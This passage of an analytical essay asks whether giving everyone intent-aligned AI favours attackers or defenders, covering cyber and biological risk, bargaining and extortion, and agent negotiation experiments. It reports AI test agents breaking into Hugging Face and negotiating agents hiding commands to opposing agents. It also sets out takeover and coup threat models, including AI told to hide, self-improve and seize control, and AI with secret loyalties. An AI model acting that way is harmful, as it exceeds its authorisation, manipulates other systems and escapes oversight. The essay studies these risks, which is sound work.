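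The NCSC still believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because defenders own the systems and can watch them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work in somebody else's network. It adds that the advantage "is not a given" and takes investment to realise. A British government trial supports both points. Officials planned a four-week pilot in which advanced AI would look for weaknesses in government networks, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. As the owner, the government could find these problems before an attacker did, but they had existed before the pilot began.

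In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as METR reported the following month. In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg wrote that companies dealing with incidents like this one had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. He cited no source and gave no details. The claim is plausible, because a company can run an open model on its own machines and ask it about malicious code without a provider's safeguards blocking the request. But help with repairs after a break-in is not evidence that open models would have prevented it. The incident also doesn't show what happens when everyone's AI does what its user intends, because OpenAI had not sent its agents to attack Hugging Face.

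### Whether real attacks have increased

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. When it published these figures in November, it said that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

That may have changed within weeks. In early December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had also confirmed that attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which lost some of its online services for days. The Canadian government and the European Commission suffered AI-assisted attacks around the same time.

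A rise that steep would be hard to dismiss as noise, but Burnham's remark is not a published statistic, and the attacks it refers to could include many minor or failed attempts. Better detection can also increase the number of attacks officials record. The laboratory results make a real increase believable, but a full year of data collected in the same way would be far better evidence of its size.

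### Biology: what AI adds to a novice's chances

AI could help a bad actor with biology by giving them a better plan or by helping them carry it out in the laboratory. The evidence on planning is more worrying. In 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced models, found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI checked the results in a real laboratory.

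Carrying out a workable plan still takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps with this practical work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to a group that could use mid-2025 AI models or one that had only the internet, and asked both groups to carry out laboratory tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful.

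The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

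The trial is evidence against the idea that a model from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks, because the difference between the groups would then have been obvious even in a small trial. The trial does not rule out the same effect from later models. It also tested only beginners, and AI may do more for someone who has a few years of training but is missing one piece of knowledge.

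These multipliers can be used in Sotos's model, where the expected wait for a catastrophe is inversely proportional to the number of people able to cause one. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at one difficult step, and every other obstacle stayed the same, the number of capable people would rise by about 40%. If AI helped equally with five steps that must all succeed, the multiplier would compound from 1.4 to 5.4, and the upper end of the interval would rise from 2.62 to more than 120. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no added danger to a very large increase.

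### Why biological defence is slower

A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but defenders against a new disease have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and protect people in the meantime.

Each step takes time that computing power does little to shorten. Researchers designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but British and American regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December. Most of the time in between went on trials and manufacturing. AI would speed up the design, which was already the quickest part. A majority with 99 times as much AI as its attackers could examine 99 times as many designs, but it couldn't shorten trials by the same factor.

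Detection also takes time, because somebody has to fall ill, see a doctor and have a sample tested before anyone recognises a new disease. If cases double every five days, an outbreak that goes unnoticed for a month grows 64-fold. At that rate, 100 cases would become about 100 million in 100 days if nothing slowed the spread. Developing a vaccine in 100 days would be a record, but the vaccine would still come too late to be the main defence against such a disease.

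Masks and air filters work even against diseases that nobody has identified yet. But people need to have them before the outbreak, and factories can't make billions of good masks in the few weeks that matter. Defenders in biology therefore need a head start of years for stockpiling and construction, while an open model catches up in four to seven months. Early access to a model also doesn't reveal which disease to prepare for, whereas in cybersecurity it can help defenders find the flaw an attacker would have used.

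Zuckerberg concedes that biological risk calls for "additional humility", and suggests that biological attacks may have been rare because there is little money in them. If that is the reason, better AI should change little. But most would-be attackers may instead have lacked the skill, and AI could remove that obstacle. The historical record fits both explanations, so it is poor evidence of what would happen if everyone had an expert assistant.

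He expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. This is probably his strongest point on biology, because AI can improve a plan without supplying the materials needed to carry it out.

### Whom equal access favours now

| Domain | Whom equal access favours at present | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software whose makers repair it fast and update it automatically | Defenders, after a dangerous transition | Moderate |
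| Old systems and software with few maintainers | Attackers | High |
| Deceiving staff and misusing accounts | Unclear | Low |
| Biological attack | Attackers, by an unknown amount | High on the direction, low on the size |

The effects of equal access to AI vary within cybersecurity because some software owners fix flaws much faster than others. For well-maintained software, the main uncertainty is whether new code will keep adding flaws as fast as AI removes old ones. The evidence is more consistent for neglected software, since attacks already cost little in simulations and repairs are slow in practice. The strongest reason to doubt this evidence is that Zero Energy, a simulated target, had no security team. A simulation with active defenders could change the estimate considerably in either direction.

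In biology, AI favours attackers because vaccines, clinical trials and factories take defenders a long time. The disputed trials of novices affect only the estimate of how much attackers gain. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and about 350 people in each group could show whether AI now doubles a beginner's chances of success. It would show less about trained people, who are fewer but start much closer to being able to do serious harm.

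## Bargaining, trade and threats between principals

Where defence is weak, as in biology, safety depends partly on whether the people who could do harm would rather make a deal. AI advisers could make deals much easier to find and enforce, which would settle many disputes before anyone considered fighting. They could also make extortion easier, because someone who can commit to a promise can usually commit to a threat too.

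### Cheaper deals

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute with a private payment, and both would prefer the result to a ban or to no limits at all. Bargaining is seldom that easy. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, lists the difficulties as finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement, and claims that AI is sharply reducing them.

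In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks, and a driver's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. Suppose 200 households would each want five cents to put up with a truck, and a detour would cost the driver $6. Nobody today would conduct 200 negotiations over five cents each, but the agents could, and the truck would take the detour because the households would want $10 in total.

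When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, one stubborn resident could wreck the deal by demanding a fortune. Krier suggests that homeowners each privately state the least they would accept, and that software combine the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Residents who habitually overstate would pay a tax on the price they claim. At 1% a year, somebody who asked $10 million for their consent would owe $100,000 a year. The tax discourages bluffing, but it also falls on people who really value their homes that highly.

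Krier expects agents to become so cheap that wealth will matter less, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents to the poor. A reader replied on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published his essay, that agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do, so a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, says that results will depend on whether agents operate within one platform or across several.

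Krier acknowledges that bargaining cannot handle every bad principal. Somebody who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", he writes, and he leaves that person to the state, which also has to enforce the contracts. His proposal could still help indirectly if fewer people with a serious grievance meant fewer destroyers, but it gives the majority nothing to offer someone who wants only the damage.

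### Abundance and moral disagreement

Growth might make would-be rulers less willing to fight for what they want. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A 2024 article with the same title works through the incentives, assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the last, so that utility rises with the logarithm of resources.

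If two parties each own half of all resources and the total grows by 50%, a party that seizes 90% of the new total gains more than twice as much utility as one that keeps half. The attempt is worthwhile with a 41% chance of success, even if failure means gaining nothing. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, a party that seizes 90% gains only about 9% more utility than one that keeps half, so the attempt is worthwhile only with a 92% chance of success.

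The incentive is weaker for a small minority. A group that owns 1% and keeps its share also becomes a thousand times richer, but it would become 99,000 times richer by taking 99%. On the same assumptions, it should try if its chance of success is above 60%. A group with 1% of the world's resources would still find that chance hard to reach, so abundance should restrain most people who want wealth. It does less to restrain people who want to dominate, because greater resources don't allow more people to be sole ruler. The 2024 article accepts that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

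People can also trade over moral disagreements. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to donate $1,000, she to a gun rights charity and he to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out. If both consider Oxfam a good cause, they can agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead, and each will think the outcome better. The trade can work even if each believes their own charity is twice as effective as the other's, provided they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

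Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, extends this to the far future. If most people want a conventional utopia and a small group wants to maximise total happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, two people who each care only about worshipping their own god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

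Ord measures the gains from trade against a default, meaning what would happen without a deal. In his example, both donors really intended to give to their own side. But if Rebecca learned that Christopher would pay to prevent such donations, she could announce one she never meant to make. She would then profit as an extortionist does, by making the default worse for him.

### Why parties who could settle still fight

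Fighting wastes resources, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both.

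Fearon's first explanation is private information. If the first country secretly has an 85% chance of winning, it will refuse anything below 75, but its opponent still believes the chance is 60% and won't offer more than 70. The stronger country can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak country would make the same announcement. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine the weapons and report only an estimate of who would win. This would work less well for cyberattacks, since proving that you know about a flaw may help your opponent fix it. Rapid progress in AI would also quickly make any estimate outdated.

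The second is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. For example, two rivals may be equally strong today, but one will have a 90% chance of winning a war next year because its AI is improving faster. The declining side can expect 40 from fighting today (half of the 100 at stake, minus 10 for the war's damage), but no more than 20 from any deal next year. Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gives the declining side 45 and the rising side 55, but the rising side cannot promise to respect it once it is stronger. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove this reason to fight. Without such contracts, AI may make the problem worse by shifting the balance of power faster than armies or economies did, and it may also increase the rewards for attacking first.

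Krier calls the domestic version of this problem tricky, because no outside court can make a government keep its word. He proposes public records of agreements and automated audits of officials. These make breaking a promise more politically damaging, which matters mainly to a ruler who still has something to fear from the public.

Fearon's third explanation for war, which he found the least convincing, is that some stakes cannot be divided. Two sides can often solve this problem with payments or by taking turns in control, and tireless AI negotiators should be good at finding such deals. But there are few such deals to find when each side insists on ruling alone permanently.

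### What a threat can buy

In his post on strategy-stealing, Christiano gives the example of 1% of agents who threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority has nothing to gain by making the same threat, since it would risk 99 units to take one from the minority.

Game theory shows how such a threat could work. Each party to a negotiation has a disagreement point, the payoff it gets if they make no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. When two parties are dividing something like money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left after both payoffs are subtracted from the total.

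Suppose the majority holds 99 units and the minority holds 1. If nobody can do any damage, the disagreement point (what each side gets without a deal) is (99, 1). There is no surplus to bargain over, so the split stays at 99 to 1. If the minority is certain to destroy everything unless it gets a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0). All 100 units are then surplus, and Nash's formula gives each side 50.

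A less extreme threat would also increase the minority's share. If the minority could destroy a fraction *f* of what both sides own, or had a probability *f* of destroying all of it, its share would be 1 + 49 × *f*.

| Fraction the minority can destroy, or its chance of destroying everything | Minority's share under Nash's formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | about 1.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
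| 100% | 50% |

A minority with 1% of the power and a one in ten chance of carrying out its threat gets nearly six times its proportional share. The result depends on how much more the threat would hurt one side than the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a method in which both players choose a fallback strategy in case negotiations fail. Those two strategies determine the disagreement point, and the players then split the surplus equally. Each player therefore has an incentive to choose a fallback that would hurt the other more than themselves.

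The 50-50 result also depends on the majority bargaining as one party. Suppose the world consisted of 100 equal groups, every group had to consent to a deal, and one group threatened to destroy everything. All of them would get nothing if talks failed, so Nash's formula would give each group 1%, and the hostile group would gain nothing from its threat. But if the hostile group could harm each of the others separately, and negotiated with them one at a time, it would take half of what each owned and end up with 50.5% of the total. These figures are not forecasts, because the formula models ideal bargainers. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) examines the power to destroy possible agreements in its own right.

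### When a threat is credible

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining under the threat of a nuclear option*, note that people often regard the power to do enormous damage as an effective way to pressure an opponent. But victims have a reason to pay only if they believe the threatener will do the damage if they refuse and hold back if they pay. They would normally doubt that someone who wants to be rich would destroy the world after the majority refused, since that person would die and lose everything they owned. A destroyer's threat is believable, but paying someone who wants the damage anyway does little to prevent it.

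The most dangerous extorter would prefer not to attack but has made the attack automatic. AI could run a weapon that goes off unless a payment arrives. An intent-aligned system would be an imperfect tool for this, because it would call off the attack if its user decided not to go through with it. The user would have to set it up to ignore any later change of mind, and then convince the victims that they had done so.

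### Refusing, disarming and punishing

A majority that is known never to pay makes threats unprofitable. Suppose 20 groups would make threats if threats worked, and each would collect 2% of the world's wealth. Paying all of them would cost 40%. If the majority's refusal is firm and public, perhaps 19 of the groups won't bother. If the last one tries anyway and has a 10% chance of destroying everything, the expected loss is 10%. Refusing therefore has a much smaller expected loss, but it carries a one in ten chance that nobody survives. This makes it a better policy against ransomware than against engineered plagues. The British government said in 2025 that it would ban public bodies from paying ransoms to hackers.

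A softer policy is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. If a fair share is 1 and somebody demands 2, the other side can agree slightly less than half the time, so that demanding 2 earns less on average than asking for 1. This works when failing to agree means a lost sale. But against a demand for 50, the majority would have to refuse more than 98% of the time, and each refusal would lead to catastrophe if the threat was genuine.

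Disarming the threatener avoids this problem. In the table, defences that cut the chance of destruction from 100% to 10% reduce the minority's share from 50% to 5.9%, even if nobody carries out an attack. Vaccines, air filters and repaired software therefore protect people from extortion as well as from attack. Arresting the group also works if the police can find it, though a group that sees the police coming may carry out its threat at once.

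Punishment can deter people who make threats for profit, provided the majority can trace the threat and survive it. But a law against threats is hard to agree on, because anyone who expects to gain from making them will object. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. It also points out that decent people are probably less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter companion piece from Forethought, concludes that threats might be quite hard to prevent and could greatly reduce the value of the future.

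### Commitment races

If a firm commitment wins concessions, each side has a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and would split them equally if both stayed flexible. If only one commits to demanding 70, the other does best to accept 30. If both commit to 70 before either learns of the other's commitment, they reach no deal and both get nothing.

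Neither always committing nor always staying flexible is stable when both sides do it. In the balanced solution, each side commits 40% of the time, so negotiations collapse 16% of the time and each side gets 42 on average instead of 50. A side that doesn't mind a collapse can do better by committing every time, because a careful opponent who knows this will give way and take the 30.

Delay is a disadvantage here too, because a person who stops to check whether the other side has already committed gives up the chance to move first. A company board or a parliament will usually be slower than one reckless individual, so in this respect bad principals have an advantage. But a commitment works only if the other side sees it in time, and a majority can also commit early to ignoring any threat made after a certain date.

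AI systems that can inspect each other's instructions might prevent some negotiations from collapsing. Each system could include a rule that if their demands are incompatible, it will accept the worst deal it finds acceptable, provided the other system has the same rule. The two parties would still disagree about who got the better terms, but they would not both end up with nothing. Both parties would have to allow inspection of their systems, which a group hiding a weapon would probably refuse.

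### Conflict faster than people can settle it

John Nay, who works on law and AI, thinks conflict between rival users is a reason not to make intent alignment the goal. In *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, he argues that people want incompatible things and that their AI systems would inherit these conflicts. The systems would act on them much faster than courts or elections could resolve them, so disputes would get out of control. He would rather build systems that follow values settled by democratic processes. One commenter replied that wide distribution might be enough to stop a few people from taking all the power. Nay expected something between wide distribution and central ownership, and argued that people whose AI gave them an advantage would be reluctant to give it up.

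Speed alone doesn't explain why the systems would fight, since it would also let them negotiate faster. Fearon's argument still applies, because even a quick war wastes resources and the users would prefer a settlement. Nay's objection holds only if one of Fearon's problems is also present, such as a rapid change in power that makes promises worthless.

Where such a problem exists, speed makes it worse, because people have less time to notice a mistake. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9% and most of the way back up in well under an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. The pause worked because the exchange had set the rule beforehand and could impose it on every trader, but no equivalent authority exists for AI agents fighting across borders.

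Adding principals also creates more relationships that can go wrong. Among 100 principals there are 4,950 pairs. If each pair independently had a one in a thousand chance of a serious clash each year, two principals would clash about once in a thousand years, but 100 principals would have a 99.3% chance of at least one clash in any given year. The danger depends on how much damage two clashing principals can do to everybody else. Families and companies clash constantly without endangering the world, mostly because they share a legal system.

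Nay's alternative also depends on enforcement. If anyone can download and alter a model, a bad principal can remove the democratic values. Krier, too, wants the law to limit what agents will do for their users, so Krier and Nay disagree less about whether limits are needed than about how much to leave to individual choice within them.

### When agents negotiate for people

Experiments in which AI agents haggle give some idea of whether equal access to AI produces fair deals. So far they have mostly involved ordinary purchases, where the worst outcome is a bad price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had different language models act as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got much better terms for their users than others, and some made mistakes such as exceeding the user's budget or accepting an unreasonable price.

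How an AI agent negotiates depends on its instructions as well as its model. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did well on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. This mildly supports the hope that spreading control of AI limits harm, since friendliness helped even between machines. But some contestants also used tricks that have no close human equivalent, such as hiding commands to the opposing agent in their messages.

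In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable proposal, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. This supports part of Nay's concern, because a seller who stopped to consult a person would have lost most of the business. Making agents wait for several offers before they choose could fix this without a human referee.

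In Project Deal, Anthropic tested how models of unequal strength trade real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In some runs, Opus, Anthropic's stronger model at the time, represented some of the employees, and the smaller Haiku represented the rest. People with Opus made more deals, sold for a few dollars more and bought for a few dollars less, on items that cost about $20 on average. Those with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, so they apparently had not noticed the difference.

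Someone with a weaker agent may lose only a few dollars on a second-hand bicycle, but the same disadvantage in every contract would gradually move wealth to the users of stronger models. People who don't notice these losses have no reason to demand a better agent. Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone a free service and auction the extra computing power would create this kind of inequality between agents. The beneficiaries would mostly be ordinary rich people and companies rather than bad principals.

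## Whether a small lead becomes total control, and whether the worst would take it

People whose agents bargain better will slowly get richer, and the fifth premise of the distribution argument is that such advantages stay limited. A bad principal ends up ruling everyone only if somebody takes total control and that person is bad, and the two chances have to be estimated separately. If there is a 30% chance that somebody takes total control, and bad people win no more often than their 5% share suggests, the chance of a bad ruler is 1.5%. If the contest favors bad people so much that they win half the time, the chance is 15%.

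### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2024 that a small lead would probably become total control, and that the worst people would probably take it, even if AI did what its users wanted. He expects the people who build the first AI with general human-level ability to make it obey them, because they like power, prefer their own values to humanity's average, and will find obedience easier to engineer than goodness.

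He doubts that the first holder will stop everyone else from getting such AI. That would take hacking to sabotage rival projects and then close monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve. So the AI spreads, and some of it can improve itself by designing better versions.

Sooner or later, one holder tells their AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Good network security doesn't prevent this, because the AI can set up robot-run factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and keep developing weapons until one works. Everyone else can foresee this, so each holder has a reason to strike first. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking although all would prefer peace. Here, the number of players keeps growing and the game is played only once.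 The winner is whoever first accepts as much violence as victory requires, so "the most vicious" win in the long term.

One reader saw a tension between Herd's claims that stopping the spread of AI would be hard and that the first attacker would probably win. A winning attacker has to prevent anyone from building a rival AI afterwards, or they will soon face a new opponent. If a late attacker could do that, an early and decent leader with fewer rivals could have done it too. Herd answered that stopping the spread could be possible but still difficult and bloody. Decent leaders might put it off until it would be bloodier still, and the worst person might then be the one who acts. This resolves the tension, but it means the danger comes from decent leaders' hesitation rather than from the technology. Those leaders may also have an easier task than a conqueror, because they only need to keep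 others from taking over for the foreseeable future, not rule them forever.

Another reader pointed out that every holder will have superhuman advisers. If a winner-takes-all fight would probably end in disaster and a cooperative alternative exists, the advisers can explain both. This argument is persuasive for anyone who would regret the war, since few of 100 equal holders would swap a peaceful share for a 1% chance of ruling. But an adviser would give different advice to someone who has a 60% chance of winning and wants no rivals. Herd also noted that people who care mostly about the very long future might accept a ruined Earth as a small loss, and that any agreement to share depends on nobody breaking it later.

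Readers also doubted that attack has the advantage over defense in enough domains, and one thought biotechnology was the only clear case. Herd replied that blowing things up is much easier than building things that resist explosions. He thinks drones with ordinary explosives or objects dropped from orbit would be enough, so his argument does not depend on exotic weapons.

But destroying a building is much easier than disarming every rival at once. If a strike has a 95% chance of eliminating each rival, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of eliminating all four rivals in a group of five. Against 99 rivals, the chance is 0.6%, and about five would survive on average. Having more rivals therefore makes a first strike harder to win, unless one weapon works against all of them, as a pathogen or a flaw in widely used software might.

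Having more holders also means having more people who might try to seize total control. Suppose a decent holder has a 1% chance of striking in a given year and a bad one has a 20% chance. With five decent holders, the median wait for a first strike would be about 14 years. With 100 holders, five of them bad, it would be just over four months. Most of those strikes would fail to gain total control, but they could still kill a great many people.

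When a reader proposed 100 AI powers, none with more than 20% of the total, Herd thought the arrangement too unstable to last more than a few years. He thought an arrangement among a handful of governments might last for a while, as it has among the nine nuclear powers, but he did not expect it to last indefinitely unless their AI systems invented better ways to cooperate. He hopes that the first people to talk with such systems will see the danger, halt further development and share the benefits.

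### How growth turns one per cent into half

Herd's hidden builder has to catch up with a much richer world. Christiano assumed that once people have set aside their investments, everyone's resources grow at the same rate, in which case a 1% share stays at 1%. If a bad 1% instead doubled their resources every three months while the other 99% took four months, the minority would double four times a year and the majority three times, so the minority's resources would double relative to the majority's each year. The majority starts with 99 times as much, so the minority would need about 6.6 years to catch up.

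| Doubling time of the bad 1% | Time to equal the other 99%, who double every four months |
|---|---|
| 3.9 months | 86 years |
| 3.5 months | 15 years |
| 3 months | 6.6 years |
| 2 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | about 9 months |

A slight growth advantage is therefore not very dangerous. In the 6.6-year case, the majority would have grown almost a million-fold and the minority almost 100-million-fold by the time they were equal. Growth that large would be very hard to hide, and physical limits might stop it sooner. If it ended when the majority had become about a thousand times richer, the minority would hold only 9% of the total. The last row is more alarming, because a group that doubles every month could draw level before a legislature had time to respond.

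A minority could grow its wealth faster than the majority by saving more. If the growth rate is proportional to the share of income people reinvest, and someone who reinvests everything doubles their wealth every three months, someone who reinvests three quarters doubles theirs every four. On this assumption the advantage from saving compounds, whereas Christiano treated it as a one-time gain. The difference in growth rates should shrink as people get richer, though, because after ten doublings they could live as well as before on about a thousandth of their wealth. It would persist only if the majority's spending kept pace with its income.

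### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Growth can also favour whoever is already ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers whether the country that leads in AI could dominate without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which produce more output. Davidson thinks growth could then get faster as an economy gets larger, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to speed up significantly.

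His illustration uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. An economy that starts larger grows faster, so the gap widens even when talent and effort are equal. The table applies the equation to two blocs that don't trade or share technology.

| Growth of the larger bloc | Its share if it started with 51% | Its share if it started with 60% |
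|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 58% | 86% |
| Hundredfold | 84% | 98% |
| Thousandfold | 98% | 99.8% |

This would leave a small minority further behind a united majority every year. The danger arises if a bad principal already controls the largest bloc, or if the majority has split into many small economies.

Trade among other countries raises the threshold for outgrowing them all to more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so if all the other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson thinks leadership in AI could raise the US share above half. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the US share to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

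No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country whose output doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, and it could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

He takes the copying of technology more seriously. Rivals can study a product, hire away its makers, or train their models on the answers of a better one. When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published a graph of performance against computing power that made similar systems much easier to build. The leader also has reasons to share. American AI would be worth most when it directed workers and machines in places like Germany. The robots those workers and machines built would then be in Germany, where they could build more. A government could prevent this only by blocking sales that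 its own companies badly wanted to make.

In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader answered that leaks would nearly stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument about leaks is a good answer to concerns about espionage, but it is weaker for robots sold abroad, because customers can take them apart.

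Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

Davidson considers a single company less likely to manage it. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would be ahead after nine months. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year, so catching up would take about nine years and competitors and governments would have plenty of time to respond. He later thought monthly doubling more plausible, because a company whose AI had already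 gone through a burst of self-improvement might have much better technology.

Military power could make all of this happen faster. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the US alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and neither conquered the Soviet Union nor prevented it from building a bomb. This was partly because the US had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders did not want such a war. A leader with AI might have greater military capacity and fewer scruples about using it.

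### Coups with obedient AI

Davidson thinks outgrowing the rest of the world would take coordination, and a small group that seized a leading country could supply it. The group could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and then forbid the trades that help rivals catch up.

Obedient AI would also make it easier to seize the country. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and coups often fail because some of them refuse to take part. An AI intent-aligned with the dictator could do their work and would not refuse. Forethought's separate work on AI-enabled coups describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI loyal to him personally. The developers of a military system could secretly make it loyal to themselves. Or a few people at a leading company could reserve for themselves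 an AI far better at planning and hacking than anyone else's.

Wide access to AI is a good defence against the last of these, because citizens and rival institutions could plan with comparable AI. It does much less about the other two. A million people with excellent personal agents cannot easily stop a robot army that obeys one man, so safety depends on whose orders the army's AI follows. If it takes orders from a lawful office, and checks that the orders are lawful, a president cannot use it as a private force. A secret loyalty built into the AI would defeat this safeguard unless inspectors found it.

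A coup plotter needs a lead only over fellow citizens, which is much easier to get than a lead over the world. If the country is ahead in AI, a plotter who succeeds also gains its lead over other countries.

### Whether the contest favours the worst

In the example of 100 holders, five are bad, and each of them is 20 times as likely to strike as a decent holder. The bad holders therefore account for 51% of the strikes expected in a year. If the first striker always won, the chance of a bad ruler would be about ten times the bad holders' 5% share of the group.

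Willingness to gamble has a similar effect. Suppose 20 people each try a scheme with a 10% chance of bringing them enormous power and a 90% chance of ruining them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, so the most powerful person would probably be a gambler, even though the gamble was a bad bet for each of them. Bad principals are also more willing to spend nothing on other goals, which helps them wherever savings compound.

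These effects apply mainly to would-be rulers. Destroyers don't want to govern what is left, and most extorters would rather take the money.

Decent people have an advantage in forming large alliances. Davidson describes 100 people with equal shares of the world economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued as long as a majority could exclude a minority, two people would be left, so each member of the original bloc would have about a 4% chance of being one of them. Selfish people who foresee this have little reason to join. People who trust each other to stop at 51, or who don't want to exclude anybody, can form a bloc and keep it.

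Bad actors could have that advantage too. Davidson expects a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a fanatical party may have more solidarity than a coalition of democracies. AI that makes promises enforceable would also let bad holders trust each other. The majority still benefits from its size, since 95 holders who act together can outspend five in any contest that lasts long enough for spending to matter.

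### Carlsmith's locusts

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose in the long run even if everyone's AI worked as intended. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard can replace him with a better one and still protect the same children. Similarly, AI could do all the work more cheaply than people without displacing what people care about.

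Carlsmith worries less about contests that all sides would like to end, such as arms races, because better technology may help them agree to stop. He worries more about rivals who want the contest for its own sake. He imagines "locust-like" value systems, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next galaxy 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose would be unwilling to do the same, and would have nothing to offer the locusts in return for slowing down.

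He admits that this is "a little cheat-sy", since he can pick whichever rival makes the problem worst, even if no such rival ever exists. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. The closest human equivalent to a locust is someone who wants power for its own sake, but such a person still has a body to protect and allies to keep.

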